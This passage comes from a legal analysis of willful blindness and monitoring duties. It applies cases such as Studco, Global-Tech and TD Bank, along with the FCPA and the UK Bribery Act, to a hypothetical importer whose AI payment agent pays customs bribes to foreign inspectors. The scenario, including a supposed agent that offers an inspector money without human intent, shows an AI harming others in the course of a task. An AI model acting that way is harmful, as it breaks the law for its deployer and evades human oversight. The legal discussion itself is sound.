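In March 2025, the Fourth Circuit reversed under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a bank rely on the account number if it "does not know" that the name and number refer to different people. The trial judge had treated the credit union as knowing what due diligence would have revealed, but the appeals court required actual knowledge. Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*, explain that an individual employee must have this knowledge, and that a court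 may not assemble it from facts scattered across the organization. The credit union did not have actual knowledge because no employee had learned of the mismatch its software detected.

Judge James Wynn agreed with this reading of the statute but disagreed that the evidence showed no actual knowledge. Taylor's first overseas transfers had set off a sanctions alert, and a compliance officer had opened an investigation that included her account's history. Wynn thought a factfinder could infer that an employee had learned of the mismatch before Studco's last two payments. He still voted for the credit union because he read the statute as requiring Studco to seek its money from its own bank.

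Studco asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Eldridge, Patel and Jaworski (2025) argued that the credit union had much more evidence than unread warnings, including at least 12 suspicious in-person visits and at least 33 reviews of the account. They also cited two Eleventh Circuit decisions that asked whether a bank had used due diligence in passing information to its staff. In *Brief in Opposition*, the credit union's lawyers, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025), said that the banks had won both of those cases, and that the due diligence rule applies only when someone in the organization already has the knowledge but has not passed it on. On October 6, 2025, the justices declined without comment to hear the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025). Such a refusal leaves the decision in place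 but does not endorse its reasoning.

### How far the credit union's defense extends

Under *Studco*, an alert that software generates and no person sees does not give a firm actual knowledge, which helps a deployer with unread alerts. But Studco claimed that the credit union should have known, which is a claim about carelessness. The decision therefore offers little guidance on a firm that leaves alerts unread to avoid learning what they contain.

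The credit union also had a statutory protection that the importer lacks. Under Article 4A, a bank "need not determine" whether the name and number match, but Congress has not excused importers from determining whether their brokers bribe inspectors. The provision does not require a bank's systems to be commercially reasonable, and the Fourth Circuit reversed a judgment that rested on commercially unreasonable conduct. Hardy and colleagues nonetheless read the decision as protecting banks only if their systems are commercially reasonable.

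The importer also sends its own money for its own purposes, whereas the credit union automatically received other people's money. In that respect the importer resembles Studco, and the appeals court thought the loss should fall on whoever dealt with the fraudsters.

The number of warnings also made the credit union's failure to read them look innocent. Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as a surname placed before a first name. At two minutes each, 1,000 warnings would take about 33 hours to review, or a full working day for four people. Volume is a weaker excuse if a firm can easily sort its warnings. Studco's payments averaged about $140,000 and went to a personal account, so a filter for large business payments into personal accounts would probably have caught them. The statute did not require the credit union to use one. A deployer that receives ten alerts a month, all about one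 broker, can't use volume as an excuse for not reading them.

### Warnings that reached someone

The chiropractor in *Musselman*, the Seventh Circuit's 2026 billing case, also asked for and received reassurance. She lost because she dismissed her employees' warnings and relied on the device's manufacturer. World Business Lenders had no such series of warnings from its own staff about Al-Sabah's claim, and it consulted people who could be liable for a wrong answer. Even so, the two decisions are hard to reconcile fully, because the Seventh Circuit asked whether Musselman's source was reliable, while the Fourth Circuit was satisfied that the lender's sources were licensed professionals.

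Musselman was an individual, but the defendant that lost *Omega v. 375 Canal*, a Second Circuit case about counterfeit watches, was a corporate landlord. Omega had warned the landlord that someone was selling fakes at its building, but the landlord kept leasing the space. A jury awarded Omega $1.1 million, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 2021, even though Omega had never identified a particular seller for the landlord to evict. Omega sent its warning directly to the landlord, about one building the landlord could inspect, whereas the credit union's warning was one of thousands in a report that nobody opened. The case is an imperfect guide to bribery because trademark law accepts a weaker suspicion than *Global-Tech* requires.

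### What courts look at

No court has adopted an official list of factors, but the same questions recur in these cases and in those from earlier sections.

| Question | Evidence that favored the defendant | Evidence that counted against the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone suspect this wrong? | Sharestates never became suspicious | Six employees questioned Musselman's billing code |
| What did the defendant ask? | World Business Lenders questioned the borrower repeatedly and obtained a tax return | Musselman asked only the manufacturer and its consultant |
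| Did the advisers have the facts? | Nothing showed that World Business Lenders hid anything from the professionals | Pentalpha did not tell its lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer |
| Did the defendant depart from its own rules? | World Business Lenders often made exceptions for its borrowers | The shipper in *Tantchev* checked other shipments more closely |
| How many warnings were there? | The credit union's software produced hundreds to thousands a day, mostly trivial | The landlord in *Omega* received a warning about its own building |
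| What happened after a red flag? | World Business Lenders asked for a new title report and a lawyer's letter | Musselman threw away an employee's research |

Suspicion matters most, because without it the answers to the other questions can show only carelessness. The suspicion must also be of the specific wrongdoing at issue. World Business Lenders first suspected money laundering, but Agee required a suspicion that Agbodjogbe had bought the house with money he had obtained from Al-Sabah by fraud. Similarly, a manager who suspects a broker of padding his invoices does not necessarily suspect him of bribing inspectors, even though checking the same receipts might settle both questions.

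Once someone at a firm is suspicious, what the firm does next is usually the most revealing evidence. An inquiry that fails can still protect the firm, because a firm that wants to stay ignorant has little reason to start one. World Business Lenders was protected by its inquiry even though nobody there contacted Al-Sabah, the one person who could have said whether the transfers were gifts. The protection should be weaker if a firm asks only people with an interest in reassuring it, or doesn't tell them what made it suspicious.

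A firm's departures from its own rules may be weak evidence of deliberate ignorance. Both lenders broke their underwriting guidelines and still won. Agee noted that World Business Lenders took a discretionary approach and expected exceptions, so one more exception was little evidence of its motives. A departure is more telling if the firm makes it only for the person it suspects, for example, if the importer requires a receipt from every broker except the one an employee has complained about.

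### When a jury may consider willful blindness

In a criminal trial, the judge decides whether to instruct the jury on willful blindness. The Second Circuit explained in Bourke's appeal that a judge may give this instruction if the defendant denies knowing a fact that the crime requires. The evidence must also allow a rational juror to find beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant was aware of a high probability of that fact and consciously avoided confirming it. Without evidence of avoidance, jurors might think the instruction allows them to convict someone for being careless. Janis, the landlord who never drove past the house he rented out, received a new trial for this reason.

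Prosecutors may argue both that a defendant knew and that, if she didn't, she was willfully blind. The Ninth Circuit said in *Heredia* that a judge deciding whether to instruct the jury on willful blindness should ask whether jurors could rationally find it even if they rejected the evidence of actual knowledge. Suppose the only evidence against the importer's manager is a broker's testimony that he told her about the bribes. Jurors who believe him will find that she knew, and jurors who don't will have no evidence that she suspected anything, so the judge shouldn't give the instruction. The instruction would be proper if other evidence showed that she had noticed the broker's round sums and told a clerk to stop sending her his invoices.

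Judges also control the question of willful blindness in civil cases. Gallagher decided the claims against Sharestates before trial, and the Fourth Circuit ruled "as a matter of law" that World Business Lenders was not willfully blind. A judge following that ruling in a jury trial would not let jurors find willful blindness on the same facts.

The threshold still leaves trial judges considerable discretion, as the close call in *Musselman* showed. In a borderline case, a defendant's best chance of keeping willful blindness from the jury may therefore be her argument to the trial judge.

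## Five deployments judged by the test

Under the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), willful blindness depends on what a person believed and what she did to avoid confirming it. In each of the five versions of the importer below, the AI agent pays the same four bribes a month among its 200 payments to customs intermediaries, and only what the importer's staff think and do differs. The findings are predictions, because the decided cases concern people and ordinary software.

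### Nobody thought of bribery

In the mildest version, the logistics manager sets up the agent, gives it the 48-hour deadline and moves on to other work. Nobody mentions bribery, and nobody proposes or rejects a review of the payments. The importer is almost certainly not willfully blind, because nobody there had a suspicion to avoid confirming. At worst it was negligent. It also did not know of the bribes in the FCPA's sense, since nobody was aware of a high probability of bribery.

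A prosecutor could reply that the manager's innocence is hard to believe, because anyone who clears goods through foreign ports for a living has heard of customs bribes. Jurors may infer what a person thought from the information she had, but this manager had very little because the brokers' invoices went to the agent. Her experience of the trade would show at most that she knew of a risk. The prosecutor would need evidence connecting her to these brokers, such as a vendor form on which she skipped the question about payments to officials.

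Galvin (2026), in *Meet Your New Colleague. It's Already Making Decisions*, advises firms to assume that regulators will look to the people who designed, deployed or failed to supervise an agent. His forecast deserves some weight because he was the first counsel for compliance and data analytics in the Justice Department's Fraud Section. But it concerns only whose conduct investigators will examine. He also warns of a "mens rea problem", the difficulty of finding a guilty mind when software did the act. Investigators may therefore be right to question a manager who turns out to lack the mental state that the crime requires.

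### A memo that names two ports

Suppose instead that the importer's compliance officer writes a memo before the launch. She warns that brokers at two ports may be bribing inspectors and recommends that someone review the payments there. The managers discuss the memo and decide against a review because of its cost.

These managers are probably reckless but not willfully blind. This depends on how strongly the compliance officer worded her warning and how far the managers believed it. "May be bribing" describes only a risk. If she had written that the brokers at those ports almost certainly bribed inspectors, and the managers had believed her, they would have met the belief requirement. They would also have been close to knowledge under the FCPA, which doesn't require avoidance.

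Prosecutors have already brought a charge based on a belief about a whole stream of payments. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the Justice Department charged a Nigerian subsidiary of Royal Dutch Shell with paying subcontractors $2 million while knowing that "some or all" of the money would go to Nigerian customs officials as bribes. The subsidiary agreed to a $30 million criminal penalty under a deferred prosecution agreement, so no court had to decide whether a belief about "some or all" of the money is specific enough.

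The best argument against the managers is that they considered a review and voted against it, as the minutes record. Under the Eighth Circuit's *Florez* decision, intentionally failing to investigate can be enough, and the recorded vote shows that their failure was intentional.

The managers would answer that they wanted to save money and that their ignorance was only a side effect. How believable that is depends partly on how much they saved.

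### What checking would have cost

Suppose the importer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of the month's four bribes. All four are among the 200 payments to intermediaries, so a reviewer can leave the other 3,800 payments alone. If she checks 105 of the 200 at random, 95 remain unchecked. The chance that a given bribe is among the unchecked payments is 95 in 200. If it is, the chance that a second bribe is there too is 94 in 199, and so on. The chance of missing all four is:

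(95/200) × (94/199) × (93/198) × (92/197) ≈ 0.049

It takes 105 checks to raise the chance of finding at least one bribe above 95%, to about 95.1%. At five minutes each, those checks take 8 hours and 45 minutes a month.

Auditors call this kind of search discovery sampling. The number of payments a reviewer must check depends heavily on how well they know where to look. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 40 of the payments go to brokers at the two ports in the memo, and 20 of those go to one corrupt broker, who paid all four bribes.

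| Payments the reviewer samples | Number of payments | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 4,000 | About 2,100 | About 175 hours |
| Payments to customs intermediaries | 200 | 105 | 8 hours 45 minutes |
| Payments to brokers at the two ports | 40 | 21 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Payments to the corrupt broker | 20 | 10 | 50 minutes |

The importer could also spread the work over time. Checking a random 20 of the 200 intermediary payments each month would take 100 minutes. This would give it about a 35% chance of finding a bribe in any one month, but a chance of more than 99% over a year.

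The weakest assumption in these figures is that the reviewer recognizes a bribe on sight. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that companies in the Panalpina freight group hid customs bribes in invoices that also contained legitimate charges, labeling the bribes "local processing" or "special intervention". If a reviewer recognizes only half of the bribes she sees, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one in 105 checks, and reading all 200 payments raises that only to about 94%. If she recognizes one in five, her chances drop to about 36% with 105 checks and 59% with all 200.

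A larger sample cannot correct this kind of error. *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a bathroom scale that is a pound off, which would give the wrong average even if every man in the office were weighed. The importer would do better to improve the check. The Justice Department wrote in its charges against Panalpina's parent company that bribes had induced officials to, among other things, overlook insufficient, incorrect or false documents. A reviewer who compared each fee with the shipment's customs papers might therefore notice a container that should never have cleared. That would take longer than five minutes, so the times in the table are probably too low.

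Even so, the figures help to test the managers' excuse. Cost would be a believable reason for rejecting a proposal to read a random sample of all 4,000 payments, since that would have been more than a full-time job. But if the compliance officer had proposed checking only the two ports, the work would have taken less than two hours a month. Checking would have to be many times slower than the table assumes before the expense became significant compared with the payments.

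However, a quick check being available doesn't prove that the importer deliberately avoided it. The time needed falls from 175 hours to 50 minutes only as the importer learns more about where the bribes are. An importer that suspects nobody doesn't know which broker's 20 payments to read, so accusing it of refusing a 50-minute job would be hindsight. A careful firm would probably start with customs brokers anyway, but failing to do so is negligence rather than willful blindness.

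Firms also skip cheap checks out of habit. Riper (2026), in *Agentic AI as Evidence*, cites a report in which more than half of companies admitted that they lacked monitoring and security controls over their AI agents. Suppose that half of all innocent firms skip a cheap review and that every deliberately blind firm skips it. Learning that the importer skipped the review would then only double the odds that it was deliberately blind. Odds of one to ten would rise to one to five, still far below what a civil claim needs, let alone a criminal conviction.

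### Alerts that nobody reads

In another version, the importer buys software that flags unusual payments. Over several months it produces dozens of alerts about round sums to one broker. The alerts appear on a dashboard that nobody opens, and nobody suspects the broker.

The importer is probably not willfully blind here either, because no person saw an alert or had a reason to avoid seeing one. The nearest precedent is the Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), in which unread warnings did not give a credit union actual knowledge. That case involved a payments statute that imposes no duty to check, so it does not fully settle the question for an importer.

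The credit union was also more diligent than its unread warnings suggest. Every day, its staff reviewed alerts from a separate system for suspected financial crime. According to the Fourth Circuit, that system produced no alert about the account that received the stolen money. The credit union read the alerts that mattered most to it and ignored a noisy report of mismatched names. An importer that reads no alerts at all is less sympathetic, though its conduct still suggests carelessness more than avoidance.

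A prosecutor could argue that a firm that buys a warning system and ignores it is grossly indifferent to the truth. The argument has some support in *Spurr*, an 1899 bank case that Kennedy's dissent in *Global-Tech* quotes at greater length than Alito's majority opinion does. In the longer passage, the US Supreme Court said that a wrongful intent could be presumed if a bank officer was "grossly indifferent to his duty" to find out whether a customer had the money. But the officer in *Spurr* had a duty to find out before he certified a check, and the issue was whether he had acted willfully. *Global-Tech* requires more than indifference. Without a comparable duty, the importer should win on this point.

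The importer's position could change quickly if an employee saw the alerts. Judge Wynn, who wrote separately in *Studco*, pointed out that an employee who had glanced at the mismatch reports while investigating the account would have seen the warnings. Similarly, a technician at the importer might open the dashboard to fix a fault, see 30 alerts about one broker and tell the manager. If the manager then has him mute the alerts, she may be willfully blind.

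### A report, followed by an order not to look

In the clearest case of willful blindness, an accounts clerk tells the manager that one broker has charged $1,400 for "special intervention" and can't produce an official receipt. In response, the manager switches off the setting that records payees and tells the staff to leave that broker's payments alone.

A court would probably find her willfully blind to the bribes that the agent pays this broker from then on. The deciding fact is that she gave the order in response to a specific report. The US Supreme Court described the doctrine as covering defendants who escape knowledge by "deliberately shielding themselves from clear evidence of critical facts". Switching off the record and silencing the people who might read it fits that description well. She both received the report and gave the order, so the importer can't argue that one employee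 held the belief and another avoided confirming it.

The manager can no longer use the time that checking takes as an excuse, because the clerk has told her which broker to check. Checking ten of that broker's 20 monthly payments would reveal at least one bribe about 96% of the time, if the reviewer recognized it. Even at half an hour each, the ten checks would take five hours. Instead, the manager took steps to keep less information than she already had.

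Her best defense is that an odd payment does not make bribery probable. Brokers overcharge, lose receipts and invent fees to keep for themselves, and she might have thought the clerk was making a fuss about nothing. But if she thought the broker was cheating the importer, she had good reason to look, because the importer could have recovered the money. Hiding the payments makes more sense if she expected to find something that would hurt the importer or herself.

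She might have switched off the payee record to hide a kickback from the broker. In that case, she would not necessarily have had any belief about inspectors, and a prosecutor would need evidence of what she thought the money was for. The clerk's exact words matter a great deal, since "no receipt" supports several suspicions and "he says the inspector wants more" supports only one.

Switching off the payee record would also hide little from an investigator. The importer's bank would still have a record of whom it had paid. Riper advises investigators to ask who configured an agent's authority and to examine its configuration files, prompts and logs, which could show when the setting was changed and from whose account. A change made the morning after the clerk's report would be some of the best evidence in the case.

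### An outside opinion, with and without the clerk's report

After the same report, a more careful manager leaves the records on and hires an outside accountant to review the brokers' fees. The accountant writes back that the fees appear to be in order. Whether this letter protects the importer depends mainly on what the manager told the accountant.

Suppose she gives the accountant the contracts and 200 invoices but does not mention the clerk's report. He checks ten invoices at random, finds nothing unusual and signs his letter. A court could well find her willfully blind for the same reason that Pentalpha lost in *Global-Tech*, which is that it hid from its lawyer the fact he most needed. Ten random checks among the 200 invoices have about a 19% chance of finding a bribe. If she had mentioned the report, the accountant could have taken all ten from the broker the clerk named, which would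 have raised the chance to 96%.

She could explain her silence more easily than Pentalpha's president explained his. She might have wanted to protect the clerk's identity, but she could have named the broker without naming the clerk. A better explanation is that she wanted an opinion from someone with no preconceptions, provided she compared the accountant's findings with the clerk's report afterward. If she filed the letter and never mentioned the report again, a jury would have good reason to think she cared more about having the letter than about learning whether the clerk was right.

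Now suppose the manager does pass the clerk's report on to the accountant. The accountant asks the broker for receipts, receives convincing forgeries and concludes that the fees are genuine. The importer should avoid a finding of willful blindness even though the bribes continue, because the manager gave an independent person the means to discover them. In *Al-Sabah*, the Fourth Circuit excused a lender that had done less. If the manager believed the accountant, she also has the FCPA's defense for a person who actually believes that no bribe exists.

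An assurance protects a firm only to the extent that somebody there had reason to rely on it. The best argument against her is that a person can disclose everything to an accountant and still arrange to get the answer she wants. She might have picked one who depended on the importer for most of his income, or limited him to checking whether the invoices added up. His letter might also be qualified, for example by a statement that he could not confirm two of the receipts with the port. If she read that and let the agent keep paying, the letter would be evidence against her, because she would have known exactly what remained to be checked.

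### The incentive not to look

These results seem to favor the wrong firm. An importer that never thinks about bribery and never reads a log is safe from a finding of willful blindness, while one whose compliance officer writes a memo or whose clerk asks for a receipt has moved closer to such a finding. If checking payments gives a firm the knowledge that makes it guilty, a cynical firm would do better not to check.

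Lawyers have drawn this lesson publicly. In *The More You Know Can Hurt You* (2025), a commentary on *Studco*, the law firm Katten wrote that failing to review the warnings "appears to have saved" the credit union. It told banks that the more they know about mismatched names, the more liability they may take on, and advised them to make sure their review processes do not give them actual knowledge. The Fourth Circuit later refused to rehear the case, according to Gordon Feinblatt's *Maryland Legal Alert for Financial Services*. Galvin gives firms with AI agents nearly the opposite advice, telling them to measure how much of an agent's activity they log and can review.

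*Studco* also suggests that a firm may benefit from not keeping records. The credit union's compliance manager made no record of his investigation into the account, although he agreed that making one would have been best practice. Without a record, it was hard to establish what anyone had seen.

One reply to the objection is that the doctrine punishes refusing to look in order to stay ignorant, but this is true only for a firm that already suspects something. A bank may be able to follow Katten's advice safely because of its statutory protection. But if the importer's manager suspected a broker and wrote that she didn't want a review to give the firm "actual knowledge", her email would be close to a confession of motive. A firm that suspects nothing doesn't meet the belief requirement, whatever its reason for not looking.

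A better reply is that checking payments exposes a firm to much less liability than the objection assumes. A person must have the guilty knowledge when she pays. If the importer reviews January's payments in February and finds a bribe, the discovery does not make it guilty of knowingly paying that bribe. It becomes guilty only if it knowingly pays more. Suppose it checks 105 payments after the first month, finds a bribe and drops the corrupt broker. It will have paid four bribes over the year, all unknowingly, instead of 48.

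This reply holds for firms that intend to act on what they find, but it is weaker for firms that look and then hesitate. A firm that discovers a suspicious fee, worries about the 48-hour deadline and lets the agent keep paying for three more months is worse off than one that never looked. Sharestates, the careless lender in *Al-Sabah*, likewise fared better than its more careful competitor. The doctrine therefore leaves firms a real incentive not to look, and it is greatest for those least sure they would give up a convenient broker.

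Someone is more likely to discover the bribes because agents leave detailed records, clerks talk, and brokers make deals with prosecutors. But discovery does not solve the problem with the test. The agent's log can prove that it paid the broker without proving what the manager believed. If she never thought about the matter, she was not willfully blind, even if every payment is on record.

The remaining reply is that the gap is justified because a manager who never suspected anything is less blameworthy than one who avoided learning the truth. A crime that requires knowledge should distinguish between them, so courts should not close the gap by treating every unread log as knowledge. But the difference in blame only justifies responding more lightly to a firm that never looks. It doesn't justify ignoring the firm altogether. If a legislature wants such firms to monitor their agents, it has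 to make failing to monitor a wrong in itself.

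## Laws under which the failure to monitor is itself the wrong

Several laws punish firms, or their directors, for failing to monitor money or the people who act for them. Under most of these laws, nobody has to prove that anyone at the importer thought a broker was probably bribing inspectors. But each law covers only certain firms or certain losses. A privately owned American importer with no business in the United Kingdom could leave its agent's log unread for years without breaking most of them.

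| Law | Who it covers | Mental state | Defense | Result for the importer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCPA accounting rules, civil | Companies with US-listed shares and others that file reports with the securities regulator | None | The records and controls were reasonable | Probably liable if it is listed and nobody checks its payments to brokers |
| FCPA accounting rules, criminal | The same companies and people who tamper with their records or controls | Knowledge that the records are false or the controls are missing or evaded | No such knowledge | At risk if someone switches off a control on purpose |
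| Bank Secrecy Act | Banks and other financial institutions | Willfulness, for a crime | An adequate program | Not covered |
| False Claims Act | Anyone who makes false claims on federal money or falsely reduces a debt to the government | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | An honest belief that the claim was true | Liable only if a false statement concerns money owed to or by the United States |
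| UK failure to prevent bribery | Companies formed in the UK or doing business there | None at the company | Adequate procedures | Guilty of failing to prevent the broker's bribes if it has a UK business and no such procedures |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Large organizations | None at the company | Reasonable procedures | At risk if it is large and a broker cheats British customs for its benefit |
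| *Caremark* duty | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | Bad faith | A good-faith effort to set up and watch a reporting system | Directors at risk if they had no reporting on customs compliance |

### Records and controls under the FCPA

Besides forbidding bribes, the FCPA requires listed companies to keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They must also have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, payments follow management's "general or specific authorization". The statute defines "reasonable" as what would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs.

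Suppose a listed company buys the importer, which has no listed shares of its own. The buyer's accounts now show $1,400 for "expedited handling", although $1,000 of that was a bribe. In *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments* (1983), a federal judge in Georgia held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) need not prove any particular state of mind to enforce the accounting rules in a civil case. The company could still argue that it accurately recorded what it knew, which was that it had paid a broker's invoice. That is a fair defense to a charge of false records but a weak one to a charge of poor controls, because the company would have known more if anybody had checked.

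The SEC can bring a controls case without proving a bribe. In 2012 it accused the software company Oracle of failing to stop employees of its Indian subsidiary from leaving about $2.2 million of sales proceeds with distributors, off Oracle's books. Oracle had not audited the distributors' margins, and an audit would have exposed the practice. The SEC did not charge Oracle with bribery, and Oracle paid a $2 million penalty without admitting the allegations.

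If open-ended payment authority counted as a general authorization, as a deployer might argue, the rule would be meaningless, because a company could satisfy it by authorizing every payment in advance. The standard of the prudent official also counts against the importer. Checking a month's payments to intermediaries would take 17 hours, which comes to about $1,000 if a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Most people spending $280,000 a month of their own money on brokers would pay that.

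The accounting rules do not cover everything an agent does. In 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that the software company SolarWinds had violated the controls rule through poor cybersecurity, because the rule concerns financial accounting. An agent's payments involve financial accounting, but its conduct on other people's websites usually does not.

Since 1988 the statute has limited criminal liability to people who knowingly falsify records, or who knowingly circumvent or fail to implement a system of controls. They must know about the records or the controls, but they need not know of any bribe. An engineer privately suspected a broker, but the finance chief who canceled the review software to save money suspected no bribes. She did know she was removing a control. If she also knew that nothing else checked the payments, a prosecutor could charge her without relying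 on the engineer's suspicions.

She could reply that she thought the remaining controls were good enough. That would be hard to disprove if the importer still had spending caps and an approved-payee list. The manager who switched off the payee record the morning after a clerk's report could not give that answer, because she disabled a working control to stop it from recording payees.

### Why TD Bank left $18.3 trillion unmonitored

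The Bank Secrecy Act makes monitoring a duty in its own right. Banks and other financial institutions, including money transmitters, must run an anti-money-laundering program with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. The importer is not a financial institution, and paying its own bills does not make it one. But the Act provides the best example of what can happen to a firm that must monitor payments and decides not to.

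In October 2024, TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain such a program, to fail to file accurate reports of cash transactions, and to launder money. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* explains that the bank intentionally excluded several kinds of payment from its automated monitoring, including most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the system that carries most American payroll and bill payments. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion.

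The bank's motive was largely to limit costs. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. Regulators and the bank's auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, but the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to late 2022 and postponed or canceled projects that its program needed. It also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers.

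Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them handled more than $470 million, much of it in large cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so they would keep processing its transactions. Another withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia with the help of five bank employees.

The $670 million equals about one dollar for every 27,000 that went unmonitored. The comparison is rough because some of the dirty money arrived as cash, but it shows that nearly all the unmonitored payments were probably innocent. It would therefore have been hard to convict the bank based on what it believed about any one of them. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, prosecutors could instead ask what the bank knew about its monitoring, and they could answer that from what its regulators and auditors had written.

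Wanting to save money can be a defense to willful blindness, but under the Act it can count against a firm. The case against TD Bank relied partly on its budget, which showed that senior executives had chosen to leave known gaps open.

The penalty was $1,886,945,780.40, including a fine of about $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of about $452 million. The bank also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. Regulators imposed further sanctions, and White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* puts the total fines at $3 billion. According to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024), the bank also agreed to cap the assets of its American banks at $434 billion. The cap may cost the bank more than the fine if it wants to grow.

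Because TD Bank pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how bad a program must be to count as a crime. The bank's record was also unusually poor, and some of its employees helped the launderers. A firm that failed to monitor but had no corrupt staff and no history of warnings would be much harder to prosecute, even under this Act.

### Recklessness under the False Claims Act

Congress widened the meaning of knowledge in the False Claims Act, a civil statute that protects federal money. Under the Act, a person acts "knowingly" if she has actual knowledge that information is false, or acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

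In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers alleged that pharmacies in the SuperValu and Safeway chains had reported their higher list prices to government health programs as their "usual and customary" prices, although many customers paid a discounted price. The lower courts ruled for the chains because the phrase could reasonably mean the list price, whatever the chains had believed at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that whether defendants acted knowingly under the False Claims Act depends on what they actually thought and believed, and that reckless disregard covers those who are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their claims are false but submit them anyway.

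This definition would cover the managers who received a memo about two ports and voted against a review. They were probably not willfully blind, but under the False Claims Act recklessness is enough.

*SuperValu* is less helpful to the government if nobody at the firm suspected anything. The hospital whose billing agent inflated its invoices was not conscious of any risk, so it may escape the Act as well as the criminal law. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a defendant can be reckless about a risk so obvious that it should have known of it. If courts decide that it can, a hospital that told an agent to maximize receipts and never audited its billing codes would face a serious risk of liability.

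The importer's bribes to foreign inspectors usually cost the United States nothing, so the Act does not cover them. It does apply to false statements that reduce American customs duties. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment of about $26 million against Sigma, which had falsely declared that the pipe fittings it imported were not subject to an extra duty on unfairly cheap goods. If the importer's agent also filled in American customs forms, and a manager knew the agent was probably undervaluing some shipments, the importer could owe treble damages even if no one had looked at any particular form.

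### Failing to prevent bribery or fraud in the United Kingdom

British law deals most directly with the broker. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense if a person associated with it pays a bribe to get business or a business advantage for it, even if nobody at the company knew or suspected anything. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company, which plainly includes a customs broker. The Act applies to companies formed in the UK and to foreign companies that carry on part of their business there.

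The importer would therefore be guilty if it had a British business and its broker bribed an inspector to release a container sooner, unless it could prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Unlike the FCPA, the Bribery Act has no exception for payments that speed up routine official work, so it would not matter whether the inspector skipped the inspection or just did it sooner. Monitoring and review is one of the six principles in the government's guidance for judging procedures. An importer with an unread log and no list of approved brokers would have very little evidence to convince a jury that its procedures were adequate.

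A firm can use the defense even if its procedures failed to stop a bribe. If the importer had vetted its brokers, sampled their invoices and asked for official receipts, a broker's convincing forgery should not by itself make the procedures inadequate. But the company has to prove on the balance of probabilities that its procedures were adequate, and the jury will know that a bribe got through.

A similar offense of failing to prevent fraud took effect on September 1, 2025. It covers only large organizations, defined as those meeting at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. The fraud must be intended to benefit the organization or its clients. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable prevention procedures or could not reasonably have been expected to have any. A large importer could therefore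 be liable if its broker understated the value of goods to cheat British customs. Australia has had a comparable offense for foreign bribery since September 2024, with a defense of adequate procedures.

All three offenses require that a person committed a crime. If the AI agent offers money to an inspector and no human wanted it to, nobody associated with the importer has committed bribery, because software is not a person under these statutes. The British equivalent of the hospital whose agent invented billing codes would escape liability under these laws for the same reason. Failure-to-prevent laws work well against firms that ignore their brokers, but they do not yet cover a firm when its software acts wrongly and no person commits a crime.

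### Directors who never asked

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company, although they seldom win. The leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996), from Delaware, where a large share of American public companies are incorporated. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for reporting information to them. Only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable.

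In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors can be liable for failed oversight if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In both cases, they must have known that they were not doing their duty. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Although the bank's compliance system had failed, the directors won because the system existed and they received regular reports from it.

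The directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, fared worse in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), where the court let a shareholders' suit against them go ahead. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although few risks matter more to a company that makes only ice cream.

Customs compliance is about as central to an importer as food safety was to the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. A shareholder could rely on that case if the directors handed all customs payments to an AI agent and never arranged to receive reports about them. If the directors received a quarterly report on brokers, the claim would probably fail, even if the report missed every bribe. The claim would be stronger if they had read the compliance officer's memo about the two ports and not followed up. In 2023 a Delaware judge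 held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also have oversight duties, so the head of logistics might be a defendant too.

*Caremark* therefore creates a reasonable incentive to monitor at all, but a weak one to monitor well. Liability also requires bad faith, which is a demanding mental-state standard. Any damages go to the company, so the foreign competitors and taxpayers whom the bribes harmed would get nothing.

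### What prosecutors ask about AI

Prosecutors use the Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, when they decide whether to charge a company, how large a penalty to seek and whether to require an outside monitor. The guidance creates no duty to monitor. In September 2024 the department added questions about AI to it.

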